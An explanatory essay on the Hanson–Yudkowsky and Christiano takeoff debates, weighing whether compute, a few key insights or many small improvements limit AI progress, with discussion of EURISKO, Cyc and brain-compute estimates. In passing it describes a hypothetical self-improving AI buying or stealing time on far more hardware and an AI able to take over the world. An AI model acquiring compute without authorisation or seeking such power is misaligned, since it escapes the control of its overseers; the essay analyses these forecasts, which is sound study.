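# Hardware or insight: what limits AI progress in the intelligence explosion debates

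## What do the hardware-limited and insight-limited views claim?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and each improvement makes the next one easier, so that machines pass quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Writers on the subject call this transition a takeoff, and half-jokingly call a very fast takeoff inside a single project "foom". Since 2008, much of the argument about whether to expect an intelligence explosion has been about what limits AI progress. Some people think the field lacks a few key ideas, and others think it lacks computing power. A third group thinks it lacks nothing in particular, because progress comes slowly from modest improvements by thousands of people.

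### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Compute grew cheaper for decades, a trend that people in these debates loosely call Moore's law. Strictly, Moore's law is the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or a factor of 32 in a decade.

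Algorithmic progress means finding better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Since cheaper chips and better methods both let a project do more with the same money, forecasters multiply the gains from each into a single quantity, effective compute. Suppose new chips do twice as much calculation per dollar, and a new training method reaches a given test score with a third of the calculation. A budget that used to buy 100 units of compute now buys 200, and with the new method those 200 achieve what 600 would have with the old one, a sixfold increase in effective compute.

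This bookkeeping assumes that a better method is interchangeable with more chips, which is fair when the old method would also have reached the goal with enough compute. If no amount of compute would have been enough, the new method's contribution has no finite size on this scale. People who think a missing idea holds AI back often have that sort of contribution in mind.

### Good's argument and the three exchanges

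The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since design is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

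Good also thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design the first such machine. His argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one before it, and how long each round of design would take.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began debating those gaps in June 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. The main series of posts started on 12 November, when Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that a company improving its own tools in secret might suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014, according to Dai and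 Crowley in the wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is an ebook that collects the old posts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a research problem about returns on investment.

The last of the three exchanges came in 2021. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that AI would transform the world gradually. Yudkowsky went through the essay in a chat channel on 14 September 2021, and the two then debated it, joined the following week by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. MIRI (2021) published the first of these takeoff dialogues on 22 November. Unlike in 2008, there was now a large language model to argue about, and both sides kept returning to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before.

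### Three views, where people usually count two

Hanson and Christiano both expect a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, but they give different reasons. Accounts of the dispute often group them together because they contrast only sudden and gradual takeoff.

The insight-limited view comes from Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 posts. He defined an insight as a chunk of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems", and his standard example was Newton's calculus. He contrasted insight with evolution in a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until the special cases cover nearly everything they meet and general addition would no longer give them an advantage. Humans can find general addition directly. If intelligence is like that, a programmer who understands it could gain an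 abrupt advantage over one who does not, even on existing machines.

Hanson accepted the definition. He replied that insights vary enormously in scope and probably follow something like a power law, with many narrow ones and a few broad ones, and he granted that the broad ones give a permanent advantage. The two men still disagreed about the proportions of broad and narrow insights. A made-up example of a thousand insights, ranked by breadth, shows how much the share from the broadest ones depends on the exponent of the power law. If the tenth insight is a tenth as broad as the first, the hundredth a hundredth, and so on, the top ten account for about 39% of the total. If breadth falls only with the square root of the rank, the top ten account for about 8%. Hanson gave no exponent in his reply, so their shared view could not settle the disagreement.

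Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a team that did so for years. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. By then its tools had replaced almost nothing already in use. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. This view, that progress comes from many small improvements, was Hanson's main position in 2008.

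Engelbart's case shows that a team can grasp the key ideas early and correctly and still not gain a decisive lead. It is weaker evidence about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability, and Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains.

The hardware-limited view gives computing power the leading role in AI progress, and Christiano's 2021 argument relies on it. MIRI summarises him as holding that the technology for artificial general intelligence essentially existed already, in systems such as GPT-3, and that people needed only to scale it up steadily with more compute over the coming decades. MIRI employed his opponent, and its summary leaves out part of his view. In the dialogues he also expected a long run of routine improvements in method to accompany the scaling, and to become more predictable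 as more people worked on them. This part of his view draws on Hanson. The measured scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, are the main evidence for giving compute the larger role.

The three views differ on what would happen if chip production stopped or if AI methods stopped improving. If the world stopped making new chips but research continued, then on the hardware-limited view progress would slow sharply once the existing chips were fully in use. If progress comes from many small improvements, it would continue at a rate that depends on the number of researchers. On the insight-limited view, the halt would matter little, because the next leap depends on somebody having the right idea. If chip production continued but methods stayed fixed, hardware-limited forecasters would expect much of the recent trend to continue, while the other two groups would expect it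 to fade.

### Four questions that run together

The debates about what limits AI involve at least four questions, and some of the confusion comes from treating them as one. A person can answer them in almost any combination. The table lists the answers that fit each view most naturally.

| Question | A few large insights | Many small improvements | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do present machines suffice for superhuman AI? | Quite possibly, once someone has the right ideas | Only after a large stock of software and know-how has built up | No, or only for a system too slow or too weak to matter |
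| What paces progress while humans do the research? | Rare discoveries, at dates nobody can forecast | The number of people and firms adding to a common stock | Growth in chips and in spending on them |
| What limits progress once AI does the research? | Little at first, since the system can rework its own design | How much of the whole economy's research AI has taken over | The supply of chips and the time it takes to build more |
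| Could one project pull far ahead? | Yes, if it finds the key idea and keeps it | Unlikely, since each gain is small and most of them leak | Only by far outspending its rivals |

Whether existing computers are powerful enough for intelligent work is a separate question from what limits the rate of progress. If they are, there is a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that already exists but cannot yet do intelligent work because the software is missing. A field could get most of its yearly gains from bigger machines and still have overlooked an algorithm that would run on a modest one. Charts that show AI improving in step with compute are therefore good evidence about the pace of human research, but they do little to rule out an overhang.

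Yudkowsky's main argument in June 2008 was that history is a misleading guide to the period in which AI, rather than humans, does the research. Science and writing made people better at improving things, he wrote, but the human brain that did the improving stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. Hanson did not find this pattern in the historical record. He thought the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the first had raised them by far the most. Three transitions are a small sample for either argument. Hanson also argued that the timing of particular inventions did not support the theory, because although writing came in with farming, few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops. He added that the power to change one's own design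 does not bring the wisdom to change it well. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his scheme, and sketched a sequence in which farming led to cities and cities to writing.

Yudkowsky later put the question in terms of a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium each neutron causes, on average, some number *k* of further neutrons. Below one the reaction dies away, slightly above one it grows at a manageable rate, and well above one it explodes. He asked what the equivalent number would be for an AI that spends its intelligence on becoming more intelligent, and described three answers:

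- In an "intelligence fizzle", each equal step in performance costs exponentially more computing power, so reinvestment soon yields almost nothing.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually as machines take on more of the work.
- In an "intelligence explosion", the AI improves its own software, or buys or steals time on far more hardware, without having to wait for new chip factories.

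Yudkowsky attributed the combustion answer roughly to Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Hanson's picture is gradual in that he spread the handover over the whole economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which retells both debates, compares his AI revolution to the agricultural and industrial ones, with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways. But Hanson also expected very fast growth. In 1998 he predicted that the world economy would come to double every month to every year, whereas growth of 3.5% a year doubles it in about twenty years.

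Someone who holds the insight-limited view can still think hardware matters. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI needs an idea to get started, but more machines are among the first things it then seeks. A forecaster who gives compute the larger role can accept that an idea starts the process and still ask how many chips are available and how much of the research consists of experiments that have to run on them.

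Whether one project could pull far ahead also depends on how well it can keep its discoveries from rivals. In November 2008 Hanson listed factors that make the best competitor much better than the rest, including lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices, and leakage, the ease with which rivals learn what the leader is doing. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added the speed of feedback into a competitor's own ability. Large insights therefore need not produce a single winner, because a decisive idea that leaks in a month gives its finder only a month's lead.

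If compute limits progress, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for it, and Christiano argued in his 2018 essay that this keeps rivals close. If an investor could raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody would have found it worthwhile six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the world without taking it over, and would have collected the profits in between. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had assumed what he needed to prove, which is that half the money buys roughly half the effect. He thought an AI below some threshold might have nearly all the parts of a world-changing system and still change very little.

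## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky say about insights and hardware in 2008?

Hanson and Yudkowsky already agreed about a good deal when the main series of posts began in November 2008, and Hanson listed the common ground on 18 November. Machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, he wrote, and would more likely than not appear within a century. Engineers might emulate the brains of particular people, or they might write an AI by hand, which both men expected to take "a few big and lots of little insights".

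Hanson thought their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In the comments reprinted with Hanson's post, Yudkowsky does not mention the 10% figure and objects only that the idea of an intelligence explosion belonged to I. J. Good.

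### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson's opening question to investors was about an imaginary, secretive company called UberTool. Engineers use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes these improvements form a loop, in which tool A helps engineers improve tool B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. When the loop is short and each tool helps a lot, all the tools in it can improve quickly together, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

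Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to develop a set of tools that rapidly improve each other. It would work in private, selling at most a few minor patents until its costs were low enough to take on established firms. Hanson asked why anyone who doubted this plan should believe that a small AI project could do the same by improving itself. His real example was Engelbart's team, which had displaced almost nothing.

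In his full answer on 26 November, Yudkowsky argued that most of the work of invention happens in the parts of the brain that Engelbart's tools did not improve. If Engelbart expected a word processor to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. A small team also gets most of its technology from the rest of the world. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%, a gain easily lost among the ordinary inefficiencies of companies and universities.

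Hanson found the low estimates hard to believe. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with 1950s tools, even at creating better computer tools. He also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the mind, since many inventions widen the range of things people can deliberately change, and each addition makes growth elsewhere easier. Yudkowsky answered that a gain in productivity counts towards a takeoff only if it leads to further gains, and that ordinary office work is a poor place to look for those.

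Yudkowsky made up the percentages to illustrate his point. His account of Engelbart is still convincing, partly because it is so close to Hanson's. Both say that a small group depends on inventions by a very large number of outsiders. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape this dependence by doing more and more of the outsiders' intellectual work itself. It would then be "a different story", he wrote. But Hanson wanted to know how a small project could get that far, and Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure starts from an AI that already has.

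### Resources and efficiency

Yudkowsky gave hardware a minor role because of how he thought about search. He treated natural selection and human invention as two examples of optimisation, which means finding the few useful designs among an enormous number of possible ones. For example, randomly rearranging the parts of a car will almost never produce a vehicle of any kind.

Yudkowsky thought the speed of a search for better designs depends on three things. The slope is the number and quality of improvements close to the present design. The resources are what the search has to work with, such as a program's computing power or the number of animals in which a mutation can appear. The efficiency is how much searching a given amount of resources allows, and it depends on how the searcher works. Buying more chips adds resources, while a better algorithm raises efficiency.

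Yudkowsky suspected that adding resources often does little. He guessed, without working through the mathematics, that the speed of evolution in a small population rises with the logarithm of its size, up to a limit, so going from a thousand animals to a million would only double the speed. He also doubted that farming, which he said supported about a hundred times as many people, had produced new ideas a hundred times as fast, especially before writing existed. He thought full-time specialists were a bigger step than the extra farmers, because a person who thinks about one subject for a lifetime gets further than a hundred people who occasionally wonder about it.

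Yudkowsky's most vivid example was about the origin of life. If someone replaced a few tons of the first replicating molecules with a few dozen modern cells, the total mass of living things would shrink to almost nothing, but evolution would jump billions of years ahead and the lost mass would return after a handful of doublings. He conceded that any search needs some matter and energy, but he thought the quality of the search mattered far more than the amount of material.

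He was just as dismissive of forecasts from Moore's law. When he was younger, he had predicted when computers would match the brain, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did. He stopped when he realised that a program need not copy the brain's algorithms, so the hardware it needs depends on how clever its design is. He decided the whole exercise was "silly and a corruption of futurism". In a comment of 23 November he wrote that the intelligence explosion would come from the AI rewriting its own mental machinery and, "to a lesser extent, hardware improvements".

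Yudkowsky's objection to Moravec's method is a good one, since nobody can predict an arrival date from chip prices without knowing how much computing an unknown algorithm will need. But the same ignorance makes it hard to be confident that the chips people already own are enough. And a low return on extra animals in a breeding population is weak evidence about the return on extra processors for a program designed to use them. Hanson did not press him on either point. Hanson explained growth by population and the use of resources, but he thought hand-coded AI was limited by software and knowledge. So in 2008 neither of them argued that hardware was the limit on hand-coded AI. Hardware came up mainly in their arguments about brain emulation and about how an AI might speed up chip design or get hold of more machines.

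### Five sources of discontinuity

On 24 and 25 November Yudkowsky named five reasons to expect sudden jumps in ability: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and magic.

In a cascade, one improvement makes another possible. Yudkowsky guessed that human ancestors became better at modelling each other, which improved their models of themselves, which made language possible, leading to politics and eventually to a preference for witty mates. Chimpanzees never began this sequence. He supposed that natural selection had applied constant pressure throughout and still produced what looks like a leap. He admitted that nobody could speak with authority about the order of events and that predicting cascades seemed very difficult.

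Hanson replied that humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees because genes do not cross easily between species. Once the key changes in the brain had happened, they could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited the advantage of whoever has them first. Yudkowsky thought a similar barrier would separate humans from AI, since a person cannot install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs. He called this the key point and said he was still waiting for a clear argument about it. Even if Yudkowsky was right about the human brain, a cascade might improve many competing AIs together.

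A cycle is a process whose output becomes its input on the next round. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. At the 57th layer of graphite and uranium, each fission caused on average 1.0006 further fissions, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes. With one layer fewer, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, has to invent a new improvement each time rather than repeat the last one.

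Under Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a reader named Tyrrell wrote that the story about Fermi established nothing Hanson would dispute. He thought that, if anything, Hanson was the one in Fermi's position, because Hanson had a model and used it to make a definite prediction. Another reader disagreed, since Fermi had described an exact mechanism and confirmed it by experiment, while Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events. Both readers had a point. Fermi could calculate how many layers his reactor needed, and nobody in 2008 could do anything similar for an AI.

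The insight-limited view takes its name from Yudkowsky's third source, insight. He cautioned that insights can cascade but do not cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a new calculus twice as powerful. Hanson answered that the breadth of insights follows something like a power law, with the qualification that a narrow insight stays useful only while the problems it applies to still matter. If so, a field has to keep replacing much of its know-how, and a newcomer with one broad idea still needs a current stock of narrow ones.

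Yudkowsky considered recursion the hardest part to explain. Suppose a programmer asks an advanced AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can switch to the new one and start its next job with a better mind. He compared this with a bond that pays $10 a year. The total received grows linearly if the owner spends the interest, but exponentially if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. In general, he wrote, recursion replaces an equation in which ability depends only on time, y = f(t), with one in which the rate of improvement depends on the ability already reached, dy/dt = f(y).

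Yudkowsky did not think equations of the form dy/dt = f(y) could really describe a self-improving AI. Even as a sketch, they leave open how fast ability y would grow when a system feeds its gains back into itself, because that depends on f. If the rate of improvement is proportional to y, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to y squared, ability becomes infinite at a finite date. If each gain makes the next one harder, so that dy/dt = 1/y, ability grows only with the square root of time.

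Yudkowsky used evolution as evidence about the shape of f. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. He concluded that natural selection had met no diminishing returns in brain design, at least up to the human level. This is evidence against the idea that each step towards intelligence must be vastly harder than the last. It is weaker evidence about what happens above the human level, or when programmers do the searching, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledged when he said that natural selection is not recursive.

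Yudkowsky used "magic" to mean things a smarter mind would think of that we cannot. Victorians asked about the future might have predicted flying machines, but probably not nanotechnology. This is a fair reason to expect surprises from an AI that is already much smarter than people, but it does not help settle whether a weaker AI would reach that level quickly.

On 1 December Yudkowsky added two more sources to his list. One was a resource overhang, a large store of resources that an AI could suddenly unlock. The other was roughness, meaning that good improvements may be spread unevenly, with a long easy stretch followed by a hard one or the other way round. Roughness can work against a fast takeoff as easily as for it, because an AI could improve rapidly for a while and then stop below the level it needs to do its own research.

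### EURISKO and Cyc

Yudkowsky knew of programs that had improved themselves without taking off. The simplest is an optimising compiler, which translates a program into machine code that runs faster. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code, but this usually gives a single gain in speed, because the faster compiler makes the same changes as the slower one. Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried everything, so a faster version would find more improvements. If the first round makes it 20% faster, the second takes the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so the multiplication factor is 0.2.

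A more impressive example was EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. EURISKO used rules of thumb, some of which could change other rules, including the ones that did the changing. It began by investigating extreme cases and moved on to cases close to the extremes. It designed computer chips and became champion of a space-war game called Traveller without having played a human. Lenat helped by pruning its rules, but it eventually stopped making progress.

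Yudkowsky thought EURISKO was in one sense more recursive than humans or natural selection, but that it failed because it lacked insight. Its changes to itself came from blind variation or simple procedures, so it searched slowly. This is a useful concession, because it means that being able to rewrite oneself is not enough. But he had no way to measure a program's insight other than by whether it stopped improving.

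Lenat had drawn a different lesson, and Hanson agreed with him. Lenat thought AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so he had started Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knows enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself. In 1993, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck, and that researchers could get only so far by adjusting a system's architecture, or overall design. Hanson pointed out that if architecture matters less than people think, a takeoff that begins with a brilliant new architecture is less likely. He also thought that anyone who rated EURISKO as highly as Yudkowsky did should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it.

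Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the system could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before. He thought Cyc would keep only a few facts about simple mathematical objects, because nothing else in it was connected to the world. He said he would not fear Cyc with its current architecture, even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon. This is a very strong form of the insight-limited view, in which neither labour nor hardware can make up for the wrong design.

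Hanson replied that the same replacement would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of the knowledge that conversation needs. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers do plenty of things chimpanzees cannot, and that "surely we just don't know" whether answering encyclopedia questions is the best weak ability to start from.

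Yudkowsky's test suggests that putting sentences into a database is different from understanding them. It does not refute the part of Lenat's view that Hanson cared about, which was that knowledge is important. Large language models have since acquired broad knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone entering it fact by fact. So Lenat was right that AI systems needed to know a great deal, and Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a bad way to teach them.

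### Past growth rates or causal models

These disagreements rested on a dispute about method. Hanson saw history as long periods of steady growth separated by a few sudden accelerations. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Based on their spacing, he thought another might already be overdue. He estimated that after it the economy would double every week to every month.

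Yudkowsky answered that extrapolation works only while the causes of a trend stay the same. Human engineers thinking at human speed had produced Moore's law, so a forecaster had no reason to expect the same trend from much faster minds. He distinguished three kinds of problem. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand each part exactly. People planning an ordinary project predict better by looking at how long similar projects took. For something truly new, he recommended the "weak inside view", his term for picturing the causes and drawing only rough conclusions, such as that progress should speed up.

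When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series failed to continue, Hanson put the probability of that between a quarter and a half. But he wanted Yudkowsky to show that Yudkowsky's own theory fitted some data. Yudkowsky had said that rare changes in the process of invention itself, such as sex in biology or science in human history, start new epochs. Hanson listed the five most dramatic events in the traditional fossil record, from the first cells to the first many-celled animals, and found that perhaps two of them matched this description.

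Yudkowsky replied that what fossil hunters and economists can count is a poor measure of how fast a search is going. For example, a new kind of wolf might spend 10% more energy a day and be 20% better at hunting. Since there are only so many rabbits, the wolf population would fall as the better wolves replaced the old ones. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he hoped there was other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky said he needed much less data because he was asking only easy questions. His two examples were whether to expect rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period, and whether the curves of self-improvement fall in the narrow range that would allow a gradual takeoff. The second was the question they were arguing about, and calling the range narrow already gives most of the answer.

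Hanson's method has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky complained that to use one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson replied that every comparison ignores some features, and the test is whether the features it keeps are useful for the purpose. For example, a hammer's weight and size help to judge whether it is easy to carry, while its colour and texture help to judge whether it would look good on a wall. His own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades.

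That is an advantage over a theory that one person has worked out for himself. But those researchers tested their concepts on economies in which human brains did the inventing, and Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens when that changes. Yudkowsky had written that economists leave the origin of discoveries to cognitive scientists. Hanson and another commenter pointed him to the literature on endogenous growth, which tries to explain innovation within the economy, and to a 1998 paper by Martin Weitzman on how new ideas arise from combining old ones. He withdrew the remark and said he was reading.

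At the end of November Hanson set out what he could not accept in Yudkowsky's view, and the hardest part was the speed. As he understood it, an AI would go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, perhaps doubling its ability every hour. That was far out of line with earlier growth rates, and it would leave rival teams no time to react. He also doubted that people would soon find an architecture that made so much difference, which concerns whether large insights remain to be found. And he doubted that one number for "smarts" could sum up what different AIs can do, which bears on whether an insight that improves one skill would improve all the others.

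### Minds and cities

Hanson returned to the subject in February 2010, comparing minds to cities. Land in and around New York, without the buildings, was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002. Hanson assumed that land makes up a third of real estate value, which would put roughly a quarter of the developed world's real estate value in the New York area. (He wrote "over 30%", but the figures he quotes give about 27%.) The land is valuable mainly because people expect to gain from the others who go there. Yet New York took its shape in the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well.

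Hanson asked his readers to imagine that some very clever people find a mathematical theory of cities. They design a far better city, people flock to it, and the planners use the trillions they earn to improve their theory and design an even better one, until they can build a war machine and enslave everyone else. Few people worry about this. Hanson's explanation was that a good city comes mostly from "getting lots of details right", so no city is suddenly much better than all the others. He wrote that minds are also vast structures whose parts depend on one another in intricate ways, and that, like cities, they improve best by gradual steps.

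The comparison to cities explains well why designs from scratch so often disappoint, since the designers do not know which odd features of the old system were doing something important. Hanson allowed that building a new city might make change cheaper if the planners know which changes are good. But he simply said that there is no powerful general theory of minds, while Yudkowsky had spent much of 2008 arguing that somebody could find one.

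Minds that run on computers are also easier to experiment on than cities. A programmer can copy an AI, change the copy, see how it behaves and then delete it, and the AI could do the same itself. Nobody can do this with New York. Such experiments make it much easier to discover which details matter, but they would still use computing time, and the more a mind resembles a city, the more of them its designers would have to run.

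## Could existing computers run a superhuman AI if someone found the right algorithm?

John McCarthy, who helped to found AI research in the 1950s, thought for decades that computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. In *Basic Questions*, an introduction to AI for general readers, he wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them. He held the same view in 1976, when Hans Moravec, then a Stanford graduate student, wrote a paper arguing that AI lacked raw computing power.

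In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He doubted that the AI ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec considered necessary.

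McCarthy also checked Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. By Moravec's own estimates, a computer would need about 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process a large picture completely, and a newer machine would need about nine hours. If Moravec was right, McCarthy wrote, somebody could demonstrate such a solution now. A program that lacks only speed still gives the right answer if people wait long enough. This is a good test of a finished program but less fair to a researcher still looking for one, who could make fewer than two hundred attempts a year at two days each.

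In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) maintained that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". He wrote that the computing power available to individual AI programs hardly changed from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. Researchers in the mid-1960s could use machines that cost $10 million, while many in the 1990s worked on personal computers that cost a few thousand. Their programs ran at about one million instructions per second (MIPS), which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. Personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997, and "suddenly" machines were reading text and recognising speech.

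Chess was Moravec's best example, because computer companies had paid for powerful chess machines throughout the long stall. Progress in chess took a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. He estimated that IBM's Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of a human brain's computing power when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his own brainpower to chess, and took this as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power.

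Later chess programs undermine that inference. In 2018 Paul Christiano said that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Deep Blue's computing power, a thirtieth of a human brain's, therefore reflected the chess methods of 1997 and is a poor guide to how much computing chess requires. Chess history still supports Moravec on timing, since the ability first appeared on an enormous machine.

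In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already close to matching the brain's computing power. He expected nobody to use a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, so AI research would have to wait until that much computing power was cheap enough for researchers to afford.

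### Slow neurons and fast chips

Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had overestimated how much computing a mind needs. In the comments on Hanson's *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008), he guessed that someone could build a mind about as formidable as a human's on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. He thought so because neurons are slow, but said the guess had "no real numbers behind it".

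In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky compared the speed of brains and computers. A neuron fires at best about a hundred times a second, while the chips of 2008 ran at 2 GHz, 20 million times as fast. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb, the hundred-step rule, that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than a hundred sequential steps, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel work was looking up stored answers, because the brain has no time to work them out afresh. He therefore thought that a correctly designed program on a midsize cluster of computers could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person, even if the cluster had less total computing power than a brain.

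Faster steps do not reduce the total amount of work, though. If matching the brain takes 10^15 operations a second, a 2 GHz processor that completes one operation per cycle falls short by a factor of 500,000. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on his suspicion that most of the brain's operations are a workaround for slow neurons, and he offered no measurement of how many are.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that the whole cerebellum is such a workaround, making up for the slowness of nerve signals. The cerebellum contains half of the brain's neurons but a smaller share of the synapses, the connections between neurons, which matter more in most estimates of the brain's computing. Leaving it out would therefore save less than half of the computing.

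Yudkowsky later made a much stronger claim in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes. He said a superintelligence could probably get human-level thought at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human ingenuity might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, though he did not know whether that would take more like a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim. He relayed the objection that handling live video takes at least a few operations per pixel per frame, which is already more than a 286 can do. He also doubted that the chip's 16 megabytes of memory could hold enough knowledge of the world.

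### How much computing does a brain do?

The most careful attempt to put numbers on the brain is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and considered four ways of making the estimate:

- The mechanistic method counts what the brain's parts do. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 crossings a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing, a model of the brain would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second (FLOP/s).
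- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can roughly do already and scales up by size. Moravec used it when he judged the retina to be worth 1,000 MIPS and the brain to be 100,000 times larger.
- The limit method starts from energy. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature pays for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP costs at least one erasure, the brain does no more FLOP/s than that.
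- The communication method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and had not checked its estimates.

Carlsmith trusted the mechanistic method most, though its estimates alone span a factor of ten thousand. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at below 10%. He called his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and warned that his sample of experts was probably skewed towards low estimates because it included only those willing to talk to him.

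The four methods can show only that a certain amount of computing power is enough, not that it is the minimum, because the best program for a task need not resemble the brain. An algorithm better than the brain's would need less, which favors the insight-limited view. This doesn't help that view if the best algorithm anyone finds is much worse than the brain's.

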